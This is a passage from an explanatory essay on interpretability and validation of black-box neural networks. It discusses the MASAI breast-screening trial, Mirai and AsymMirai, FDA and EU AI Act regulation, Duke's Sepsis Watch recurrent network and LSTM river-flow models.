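AI-supported reading found 29 per cent more cancers, with a 95 per cent interval of 9 to 51 per cent, and needed 44.2 per cent fewer readings. But finding more cancers isn't always good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Detecting these is called overdiagnosis. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Each group had only three cases of the least aggressive grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, which is somewhat reassuring.

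The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, but the difference is only 11 cases, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers showed what they had set out to show, that the rate with AI support was at most 20 per cent higher. AI support may well reduce interval cancers, but the trial did not establish this.

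The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found, which for the AI group is 338 / (338 + 82). Screening and the following two years together turned up 420 cancers in that group and 355 in the other. Two random groups of this size should have started with about the same number of cancers, so most of the additional ones were probably not about to cause symptoms. Many would presumably have been found at the next screening, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others may be overdiagnosis. The sensitivity figure counts both as successes, and separating them will take longer follow-up.

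### What the trial can establish without an explanation

None of these results depends on knowing how Transpara works. ScreenPoint Medical, the company that sells it, keeps the software and source code secret, so the network is a black box for commercial as well as technical reasons. Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups should have differed only in how radiologists read their mammograms. Pathologists confirmed the cancers from tissue samples. If the network had relied on something strange, that would have shown up as missed cancers or false alarms, at least among these women. Doctors have likewise long prescribed drugs that trials showed to work before anyone knew how.

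MASAI, however, tested a procedure that included radiologists. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women whom the program placed in the highest-risk group, and so filtered out many false alarms. The gain in detection was 20 per cent among the first 80,000 women, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that it later grew because the radiologists got used to the program and came to trust it more. Two earlier prospective studies, in Sweden and Hungary, used AI differently and found only 4 to 5 per cent more cancers. It isn't clear how much of MASAI's larger gain came from the network, the visible scores or the marks on the images.

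The trial used one version of the software, 1.7.0, on mammograms from one manufacturer's machines. In comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez adds that the trial took place in a single country, recorded no data on ethnicity and relied on radiologists with moderate to high experience. Any of these limitations could affect how well the results apply elsewhere. The COVID-19 detectors that relied on the source of the X-ray did badly on images from other sources. Because people don't know which features Transpara uses, they can't judge whether a different scanner is likely to alter them, so they have to test the program again in each new setting and after each substantial update.

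Some developers and researchers already want to go further than MASAI and let networks clear some scans without a radiologist reading them. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 stored examinations, in which radiologists would read only the scans that a network rated as high-risk. This would cut their reading by about 70 per cent and miss 2.7 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for a program that reports normal screening results without direct review by a radiologist. MASAI offers little support for either approach, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

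### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for serious decisions people should build a model they can follow instead of using a black box and trying to explain it afterwards. The paper, which a journal published in 2019, is a common starting point for this debate.

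Her main argument is that if an explanation were perfectly faithful to a network, people could use it instead of the network. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a program that used only those two could have produced a similar pattern.

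Rudin also disputes the common belief that a model people can read must be less accurate. On data from Broward County in Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1 per cent in performance. Being able to read the models helped far more than the choice of algorithm, because the team could find and correct mistakes in the data.

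These examples involve facts that mean something on their own, such as a person's age, unlike the millions of individual pixels in a mammogram. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but thinks designers can build some forms of it into an image network without losing accuracy.

Rudin proposes two rules for regulators. The first would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that others could see how much accuracy the black box adds. The MASAI results counter part of her argument, since they showed benefits that didn't depend on any explanation. But they don't help anyone find out why a network fails at a new hospital, which is the kind of troubleshooting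 Rudin has in mind.

### Mirai and its simplified counterpart

Breast cancer also offers a direct test of her view, because researchers have built an interpretable counterpart to Mirai, a well-known black box from 2021. Mirai estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next one to five years, even if her current mammogram looks normal. Screening programmes could use such estimates to invite high-risk women more often. *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* puts Mirai's training set at 210,819 examinations from 56,786 patients.

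Mirai works in four steps, which *Artificial Intelligence and Medicine* (2022) sets out. A convolutional network first turns each of the four standard images, two of each breast, into a list of numbers. A second network, a transformer, combines the four lists into one. A third part estimates risk factors such as age and family history from that list, in case the clinic hasn't supplied them. The last part turns everything into a risk for each year. In outline, the risk of cancer within k years is

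r(k) = σ(B + H₁ + … + Hₖ)

where B is a baseline, each H is an amount of zero or more for one additional year, and σ is the same sigmoid function as in an LSTM's gates. If B is −5, H₁ is 0.5 and H₂ is 0.3, the risk is 1.1 per cent within one year and 1.5 per cent within two. The risk can never fall as the period gets longer. This last step is easy to follow, but the transformer before it can mix information from anywhere in the four images.

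*Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting risk?* describes Mirai as largely a black box and states that it is unclear why it appears to perform well.

Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) accidentally found a clue to how Mirai predicts risk, which they report in *AsymMirai*. Rudin was one of the project's two senior researchers. The team wanted to run Mirai on public collections that contained images of only one breast, so they used a mirror image in place of the other. Mirai rated every such woman as low-risk. When they did the same with complete examinations, the predicted risk stayed low even for women with lesions that needed attention. If Mirai judged each breast separately, it should have given these women high scores, because the lesion appeared on both sides. It probably relies heavily on differences between left and right. However, part of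 the effect could come from the mirrored images being unlike any in the training data, since no real woman is perfectly symmetrical.

AsymMirai uses only these differences. It keeps Mirai's convolutional network and replaces the transformer with a comparison. *VMRA-MaR* (2025), a later model that builds on it, writes the comparison as

D(i, j) = √ Σ (L(c, i, j) − R(c, i, j))²

L(c, i, j) is the activation of channel c at position (i, j) for the left breast, R is the same for the right breast after flipping, and the sum runs over all channels. If there were only two channels and the breasts differed by 3 in one and by 4 in the other, D would be 5. AsymMirai finds the window with the largest difference in each of the two views and averages the two results to get a single score. Each window covers a twenty-fifth of the image, and AsymMirai can draw it on the mammogram. Unlike a Grad-CAM heatmap,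 this drawing shows the quantity that the model used.

The team compared both models on screening mammograms from Emory University in Atlanta. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Cancer within | Women with enough follow-up | Mirai | AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 2 years | 10,523 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 4 years | 6,807 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
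| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Donnelly and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but all five differences were statistically significant. Over five years, Mirai scores 0.21 above chance and AsymMirai 0.16, so the simpler model loses about a quarter of that advantage. Rudin's stricter proposal would not have banned Mirai, because the interpretable model doesn't perform equally well. Her weaker proposal would have required Mirai's developers to publish the gap, and a clinic could then decide whether the extra accuracy was worth the opacity.

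AsymMirai is also an incomplete explanation of Mirai. The correlation between their scores was about 0.7, so one set of scores accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that when the two models disagree, nobody can explain what Mirai did. This is the fidelity problem that Rudin described, and it applies to her own group's model when people use it to explain Mirai, though not when they use it by itself to predict risk.

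### What the interpretable model makes visible

The window on the mammogram lets a radiologist catch some mistakes. Three women without cancer received raised scores: one because an implant appeared in one image but not in its counterpart, one because of poor positioning, and one because of harmless calcium deposits. Mirai was right about the woman with the implant but also overestimated the risk of the other two, and a radiologist could not tell why from its score alone.

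The team also found that AsymMirai did much better for women in whom it picked out the same tissue year after year. In 183 of these women, its AUC for cancer within three years was 0.92. That is impressive, but the group was small, the researchers selected it after looking at the model's output, and very few of the women had cancer. The model had mostly identified women whose breasts hardly changed, rather than detecting early abnormalities as the researchers had expected. Only 0.9 per cent of these women developed cancer, compared with 2.6 per cent of the whole collection.

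*VMRA-MaR* builds on this idea by raising the risk score when the most asymmetrical spot stays in nearly the same place. The Emory data give some reason for caution, because a stable location made AsymMirai's predictions more reliable but went with lower risk on average.

AsymMirai's interpretability is also questionable. It shows where the two breasts differ most according to Mirai's convolutional network, but the difference is a sum over channels whose meaning nobody has worked out. A radiologist can't tell from the output whether the software reacted to dense tissue, calcium or a distorted outline. The logistic regression in the COVID-19 audit had the same limitation.

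Because AsymMirai keeps Mirai's network, it is also less accurate for African American women than for white women. For cancer within three years, AsymMirai's AUC was 0.63 for African American women and 0.73 for white women, while Mirai's was 0.69 and 0.77. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the gap to Mirai's training data, only 3.75 per cent of which came from African American patients. Readers of an AsymMirai heat map would not notice the gap. The team found it by measuring accuracy separately for each group, which works equally well on a black box.

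Tests in other countries show how much such measurements matter. Researchers often report Mirai's accuracy as a C-index, which works like an AUC but accounts for when each cancer appears. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* gives values of 0.76 to 0.81 for test sets from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk in Mexican women* reports only 0.63. The value was 0.63 on one manufacturer's machines and 0.55 on another's, but the intervals are too wide to be sure that the machines caused the difference.

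Later work has blurred the division between the two kinds of model. *Mammo-FM* (2025) describes a version of AsymMirai with a newer image network, trained on both cancer diagnoses and Mirai's own five-year predictions. This could narrow the gap in accuracy, but the interpretable model may also learn Mirai's mistakes.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most AI devices count as moderate-risk. They reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance tests. The procedure usually doesn't require a randomized trial or an explanation of how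 a network reaches its outputs.

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to the software company IntuitionLabs, which also quotes the agency's warning that the list is not comprehensive. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) gives the same total. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96 per cent of the 1,247 devices in an earlier count had come through the FDA's 510(k) pathway. Risk prediction software is also starting to reach the agency. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) at the end of November featured software that estimates breast cancer risk up to five years ahead from 3D mammograms.

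Few of these products have evidence like MASAI's. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The count misses unregistered trials, but the shortage is too large for them to explain most of it. A good trial can make up for the lack of an explanation, but doctors have neither a good trial nor an explanation for most cleared devices.

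The FDA's expectations about transparency are mostly recommendations. It encourages companies to include information about AI in the public summaries of their products. In principles issued in 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators asked developers to communicate a device's purpose, development and performance, and its logic where available. American law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its advice, but programs that analyse medical images don't qualify.

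A company can also agree on future changes with the FDA in a predetermined change control plan, and then make them without a new application. This is sensible for software that improves often, but the version a hospital uses may no longer be the one researchers tested.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs certification by an outside body, as diagnostic software generally does. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for hospitals to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and when it may fail. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

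Neither article requires anyone to be able to trace a network's computation, so an opaque program with good instructions and thorough testing can probably comply. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A breast-screening program is instead high-risk under the provision for regulated products, so this right does not cover it.

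These duties are not yet in force for medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. Until then, manufacturers mainly have to satisfy the EU's existing rules on medical devices, which require clinical evidence but not an interpretable model.

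### Telling patients

A woman whose mammogram goes through such a program may never hear about it. Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a Note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that American doctors should have to tell her. Rodriguez starts from *Canterbury v. Spence*, which required doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would consider important to a decision about care. Courts already consider who makes a medical judgement relevant, for example when a trainee takes part in an operation or a hospital sends scans elsewhere for reading. Rodriguez reasons that the same should apply when a machine makes part of the judgement.

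Rodriguez's proposed rule would apply once AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis rather than serving as a background tool. Patients would have no right to veto the AI or insist on a purely human reading. The rule also wouldn't require a technical explanation, which doctors couldn't give because even the AI's developers don't understand its computation.

It will sometimes be hard to say whether a program is a tool or a participant, but one used as in MASAI would probably count as a participant, because its score determined whether a second radiologist looked at the images. The trial also suggests that it is practical to tell women about the program. The researchers described the study in invitation letters and text messages, and only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening opted out. However, those women were deciding about a trial in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram,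 so more might object to a program that works alone.

Disclosure of this kind respects a patient's right to know who or what assessed her scan, but it doesn't help her decide whether to trust the result. For that, she would need to know how often the program misses cancers in women like her, on the machine her clinic uses. A hospital could give her that information without explaining the network, if someone had measured it.

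## Sepsis Watch: a recurrent network in an emergency department

In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using a recurrent network to monitor emergency department patients for sepsis. The team that built the system, Sepsis Watch, measured the network's accuracy but decided not to explain its scores. They told staff that nobody could give a reason for a high score, and they left the diagnosis to doctors.

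Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) reports that about one in five patients admitted to the hospital develop it, and about one in ten of those die there. No single test confirms sepsis, several definitions compete, and experts who review the same cases often disagree. Treatment is much more uniform. Medicare, the US public insurer, requires hospitals to report how often they complete a fixed set of steps, called a bundle, within three and six hours. The early steps include antibiotics, a blood culture to look for bacteria, and a test for lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen.

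### What the network reads

Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, developed the network on 42,979 hospital admissions. Its 86 inputs include age and existing illnesses, which stay fixed during a visit, and vital signs, laboratory results and drugs, which change. Every hour the network estimates the probability that the patient will meet a definition of sepsis within the next four hours. The definition requires at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body (such as fever and a fast pulse), an order for a blood culture, and at least one sign of organ failure.

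Recurrent networks generally need inputs at regular intervals, but hospital measurements are irregular. A nurse may check a patient's pulse several times an hour, while the laboratory measures lactate once a day or never. The team filled the gaps with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that treats each measurement as a curve known only at certain moments and calculates a range of likely values for the rest. With a single known value y, the calculation for another time is

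estimate = m + ρ(y − m)

uncertainty = s√(1 − ρ²)

where m is the usual average, s is the usual standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation between values that far apart in time. Suppose heart rates average 80 with a standard deviation of 15, and a patient's was 110. If the correlation after one hour is 0.8, the estimate is 104, give or take 9. If it is only 0.2 after ten hours, the estimate falls back to 86, give or take almost 15. The multi-output version that Bedoya and colleagues used also learns how different measurements vary together, so a recent drop in blood pressure can change the estimate of a lactate level that nobody has measured.

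The system draws hourly values from these distributions and passes them to the recurrent network, together with the fixed facts and markers for missing values. The markers are informative because doctors order tests when they suspect something. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, report that the network predicted better when its input also showed whether staff had taken a measurement or given a drug in a given hour. The team left the Gaussian process out of the first live version, which saved engineering work and reduced accuracy only slightly.

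### From a score to a phone call

An earlier warning system at Duke sent alerts straight to the staff treating the patient. For some high-risk patients it produced more than 100 pop-ups a day, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of the notifications. Sepsis Watch therefore has a nurse between the software and the doctor.

The nurse belongs to the hospital's rapid response team, works outside the emergency department and follows its patients on a tablet. A patient whose risk score exceeds 60 per cent appears on a red card. A black card means the patient already meets the definition of sepsis. Ordinary rules check for this every five minutes, without the network. The nurse phones the emergency doctor about every red or black card. If the doctor decides to treat the patient for sepsis, the nurse tracks the bundle and calls again about any missing steps. The nurse may not diagnose or treat sepsis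 independently. In a three-month silent test before the launch, about 14 patients a day met the definition and about 7 were at high risk.

### Accuracy and false alarms

Bedoya and colleagues compared the full network, including the Gaussian process, with three simpler statistical models and three scores that clinicians use. They allowed each method an average of three alarms an hour and counted how many of the 17.9 daily sepsis cases it caught early.

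| Method | AUC | Cases caught early per day |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with Gaussian process | 0.88 | 10.5 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.836 | 10.1 |
| Cox regression | 0.849 | 9.5 |
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 8.0 |
| SIRS score | 0.756 | 5.8 |
| NEWS score | 0.619 | 3.0 |
| qSOFA score | 0.481 | 2.2 |

The network beats the clinical scores by a wide margin but the better statistical models only slightly. A Cox regression is far easier to read than a recurrent network because it gives each variable one weight, and it caught only about one fewer case a day. That difference adds up to several hundred patients a year, which could justify using the less readable model if earlier warnings help them. The team published the comparison, as Rudin's weaker rule for black boxes would require.

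The AUC rose to 0.943 on emergency visits from 2018. Bedoya and colleagues suspect it rose because the newer data included many low-risk patients who went home, and such patients are easy to tell from septic ones. Sendak and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 20 per cent at the threshold for a red card, so about four in five high-risk warnings are still false.

The network has also done well outside Duke. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency department visits at another American health system, Summa Health. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites, so performance didn't collapse as it did for the COVID-19 detectors. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages the share of correct alarms over all possible thresholds, was only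 0.177 to 0.252. Duke developers and employees of Cohere Med, the company that licensed the network, also co-wrote the preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, so the test wasn't independent.

Good results at Summa don't guarantee good results everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined a different program, supplied by the records company Epic to hundreds of American hospitals. Across four health systems, the program's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but it produced many alerts and had a low positive predictive value.

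### Why a risk score is harder to show than part of an image

A doctor can look at the area a heat map highlights on an X-ray and judge whether it shows disease, even though the map may misrepresent what the network relied on. A sepsis score isn't based on an image that a doctor could check this way. After twelve hours the network has received 86 variables twelve times, so an attribution method would produce 1,032 scores, not counting those for the missing-value markers. Many of these scores would be for values that the Gaussian process had estimated, not for actual measurements.

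Interactions between measurements make the scores harder to interpret. Suppose a network adds 40 points to the risk only when blood pressure has fallen and lactate has risen, and adds nothing for either change alone. A method that divides the credit fairly gives each change 20 points. A doctor might conclude that correcting the blood pressure would lower the risk by 20 points, but the risk would fall by 40. The order of events also matters. A heart rate of 110 is a bad sign in a patient whose rate was 80 an hour ago and a good one in a patient whose rate was 140. The recurrent network combines the measurements and their order in its hidden state, which has no units that a doctor would recognise.

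Some inputs also record what staff did. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an attribution method could correctly show that antibiotics raised a patient's score. A reader could easily take this to mean that the antibiotics had made the patient worse. Bedoya and colleagues ranked the variables by importance and warned that their relationship to sepsis isn't necessarily causal. Such a ranking describes the network in general and doesn't explain why one patient has a red card.

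### What the team did instead of explaining the score

Clinical leaders at Duke willingly gave up interpretability for accuracy, partly because sepsis has many causes but much the same treatment. Elish, an anthropologist who followed the project before its launch, contrasts sepsis with cardiogenic shock in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018). In cardiogenic shock, the heart can't pump enough blood, and the right treatment depends on the cause. The developers distinguished between proving that a model works and proving how it works. They told Elish that an uninterpretable model needed more rigorous testing because no one could interpret it.

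Sendak and colleagues recommend four practices to other hospitals. One is to define the problem locally before choosing the technology. Duke's clinicians thought that most failures in sepsis care came from missed follow-up rather than missed diagnoses, so most of the software's functions track treatment.

They also advise building relationships with the people affected. Nurses and doctors chose the input data, reviewed patient records to set the threshold and tested the screens. The developers showed hospital managers statistics and showed frontline staff individual cases, including ones the network had got wrong.

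The third practice is respect for professional discretion. Staff received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, modelled on a drug label, which gives the network's accuracy, warns against using it in intensive care without further evaluation, and states that the network gives no rationale for high scores. Clinicians have to combine the score with everything else they know about the patient.

Sendak and colleagues call for continuous feedback between developers and users. A committee of doctors, nurses and managers met monthly during the pilot, and an outside board monitored safety. The developers kept a 55-inch screen in their office that showed the network's current scores. They also discussed switching the system off if care did not improve.

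The hospital estimated that these practices took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. They also can't reveal everything an explanation might. If the network relied on an odd cue that worked equally well in every test, neither the committee nor the screen would reveal it.

### What clinicians thought of it

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with eight rapid response nurses and seven emergency doctors, held a few months after the launch. Four of the 15 had helped develop the system, which may have made the results more favourable. The nurses generally trusted the system, and their trust grew as they saw it identify patients who turned out to have sepsis. The doctors trusted it less. They mentioned missed cases and false alarms, and some complained that calls interrupted their work without giving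 them any new information.

Some doctors wanted to know why the system had flagged a patient who didn't look septic, but the nurses couldn't tell them. "I don't know exactly why the app is populating them that way," one nurse said. Nurses began reading the patient's chart before each call so they could discuss the symptoms and test results. The designers had not planned this step. The nurse could then give the doctor reasons to consider sepsis, but nobody knows how often those reasons matched what had raised the score.

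One doctor suspected that the network gave too much weight to blood cultures, because a call from Sepsis Watch came about an hour after he or she ordered them. This may be true, but the definition of sepsis requires a culture order, so a new order could have completed the definition and produced a black card without any contribution from the network. The doctor had no way to tell which part of the system caused the calls.

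A study of another sepsis program, TREWS, found less demand for explanations. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians at one hospital for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022). None fully understood the program, and some wrongly believed it just checked measurements against fixed limits. The clinicians said knowing its logic in an individual case wouldn't change their decisions. Their trust came from using it, from colleagues' recommendations and from studies of its accuracy.

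However, TREWS gave these clinicians more information than Sepsis Watch does. An emergency doctor quoted in Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* says that a list of reasons appears beside each warning. The developers also delayed alerts until the patient showed a sign of organ failure that staff could check. The interviews therefore show that clinicians can use a system without understanding its mathematics, but not that they would be as content with a score alone.

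### Weak evidence that patients benefited

The evidence that Sepsis Watch saves lives is weak. Before the launch, 50.9 per cent of Duke's emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours, and 8.9 per cent died in hospital. The team planned to compare these figures with later ones rather than randomise patients, partly because the specially trained staff might have treated both groups differently from before. The registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, describes an observational study of the model's introduction for all adult patients. As of late 2026, there appears to be no peer-reviewed report of the model's effect on deaths.

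The published claims come from less formal sources. In Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*, a team member reports that bundle completion rose from an average of 28 per cent to 63 per cent in the first two quarters of use. The 28 per cent figure is so far below 50.9 per cent that it probably measures something else, such as completion of more steps. HIMSS, a health technology organisation whose certification scheme Duke used, credits the program with a 31 per cent fall in sepsis mortality, but its promotional page gives no dates, comparison group or study design.

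Even an accurate before-and-after comparison could mislead. Duke added trained nurses, reminder calls and weekly performance reports along with the network, and any of these could have improved care. The program may also have changed who counted as septic. If phone calls lead doctors to order more blood cultures, more patients with mild illness will meet the definition of sepsis. Suppose 9 of 100 septic patients die, and the program adds 30 patients with milder illness who all survive. Mortality then falls from 9 per cent to 6.9 per cent, a relative drop of 23 per cent, even though the program saved no lives.

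Other sepsis programs have somewhat better evidence, though it comes from two studies that did not randomise patients. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared two emergency departments before and after they introduced a different network. Bundle completion rose by 5.0 percentage points and deaths in hospital from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. For TREWS, deaths were 18.7 per cent lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that this is an association, since a slow response may reflect an overworked team whose patients would have done worse anyway.

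### Do clinicians need reasons?

London (2019), Babic and colleagues (2021) and Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) argue that sound validation is enough for clinical use and that explanations can mislead. Sendak and colleagues support a similar position by drawing a comparison to laboratory tests. Most doctors know how often a blood test is wrong but not exactly how it works, and they rely on regulation to keep it accurate. In experiments, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from biased advice, which also suggests that an explanation can reassure people without helping them.

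The comparison with laboratory tests is imperfect, however. A doctor can ask a pathologist who understands the test about a strange blood result, but neither the nurse nor the developers can explain why Sepsis Watch gave a strange score.

Supporters of explanations also argue that validation can miss serious errors. Elish recounts a case in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, while a doctor who saw that the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk would probably have objected. Defenders of validation can reply that developers should find such errors before a hospital uses the model, and that a busy doctor is badly placed to do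 it for them. Henry and colleagues found that clinicians had little time for the program's more detailed explanations. But to find such errors, somebody must still be able to read the model, or at least test it for the right mistake.

Doctors also have to answer for their decisions. Nurses told Sandhu that some doctors feared malpractice claims if they dismissed a warning and the patient then developed sepsis. Defenders of validation can best reply that doctors should justify treatment by the patient's condition rather than the network's calculation. A fever, low blood pressure and rising lactate are good reasons for antibiotics, however the network produced its warning. Sendak and colleagues accept that clinical decisions need justification even if the network's scores don't, and that connecting scores to decisions takes considerable work.

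This answer is convincing when the patient has visible signs of sepsis, but much less so before they appear, when the network's warning is most valuable. One Duke nurse complained that doctors wouldn't treat patients with stable vital signs, although the tool was meant to catch sepsis while patients were still stable. The doctor then has only the score, which is wrong four times out of five. Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on a warning before symptoms appeared. The clinicians suggested evidence from a clinical trial, or seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert. Both are forms of validation rather than explanation, but Sepsis Watch doesn't have that trial evidence.

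Clinicians may want something different from what either side offers. Mingels (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about software that supports medical decisions. The AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about when to use a program, what to do with its output and how it fitted into their work. Some learned how a program behaved by experimenting with it. Eight clinicians are too few to represent the profession, and their needs differed with their roles, but their priorities resemble those of the clinicians who used TREWS. The interviewed clinicians also left much of the responsibility for trust and accountability to their institutions, yet reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertain or wrong output.

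## River-flow LSTMs: reading physical quantities from memory cells

Hydrologists, who study the movement of water, are better placed to examine a recurrent network's memory than doctors, who have no independent measurement to compare with the hidden state of Sepsis Watch. A river's flow depends on rain and snow that fell weeks or months earlier, so a network that predicts it must retain something about past weather. Hydrologists have good reason to expect that memory to contain the amounts of water stored as snow, in the soil and underground.

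These networks are rainfall-runoff models. They take the weather over a river's basin, or catchment (the land that drains to one point), and predict the river's discharge at that point, usually day by day. Authorities use such predictions to warn of floods, design flood defences and manage hydropower plants.

### Why LSTMs took over and why some hydrologists object

In a traditional rainfall-runoff model, hydrologists write equations for how water moves between stores representing snow, soil and groundwater. They then adjust the parameters until the calculated discharge matches past records. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) point out in *NeuralHydrology* that a basic difficulty with this approach is that much of the water moves underground, where conditions vary from place to place and detailed information is rarely available.

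An LSTM learns the relationship between weather and river discharge from the records alone, and researchers can train one model on hundreds of basins. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling*, write that LSTMs trained on many basins consistently predict more accurately than traditional models and models built for one site. De la Fuente et al., in *Toward interpretable LSTM-based modeling of hydrological systems*, write that LSTMs also predict other quantities well, including water temperature, groundwater levels and snowpack. Transformers have not replaced LSTMs in this field. *A Deep State Space Model for Rainfall‐Runoff Simulations*, which proposes a rival architecture, still uses the LSTM as its benchmark.

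The usual measure of accuracy is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − Σ(Q_model − Q_observed)² / Σ(Q_observed − Q_average)²

Q is the discharge on one day, Q_average is the average of the observed discharges, and the sums run over all days. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. Suppose a river carries 1, 2, 6 and 3 units of water on four days, an average of 3. The squared differences from the average add up to 14. A model that predicts 1, 3, 5 and 3 has squared errors that add up to 2, so its NSE is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86.

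Many hydrologists think a high score isn't enough and that models "must work well for the right reasons", a phrase Kratzert and colleagues quote from an older paper. The concern is partly practical, because a model that has learned how snow melts should cope with an unusually warm winter, but one that has learned that the river rises in April may not. Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, writes that it remains unclear exactly how LSTMs achieve their impressive results. He adds that traditional models have a similar problem, because developers judge both kinds almost entirely by how well they fit discharge records.

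### A memory cell as a store of water

The update of an LSTM's cell state looks a lot like the equation for the amount of water in a store. If a store keeps a share r of its water each day and then receives new water, its content S follows the first equation below. A memory cell follows the second, where f is the forget gate, i the input gate and g the new information.

S(t) = r · S(t−1) + new water

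c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

The forget gate thus has the same role as r. Suppose a cell holds the value 100 and nothing new arrives. With the forget gate at 0.99, about 50 is left after 69 days and about 37 after 100 days.

Snow melts at a varying rate, which an LSTM can track because it recalculates its gates every day, partly from the weather. If the forget gate stays at 0.999 during a hundred days of frost, a stored value of 100 falls only to about 90. If the gate then drops to 0.8 for ten days of thaw, the value falls below 10. In their study of large samples of rivers, Kratzert and colleagues give this long memory as a reason LSTMs suit snow, which builds up and melts over much longer periods than a rainstorm lasts.

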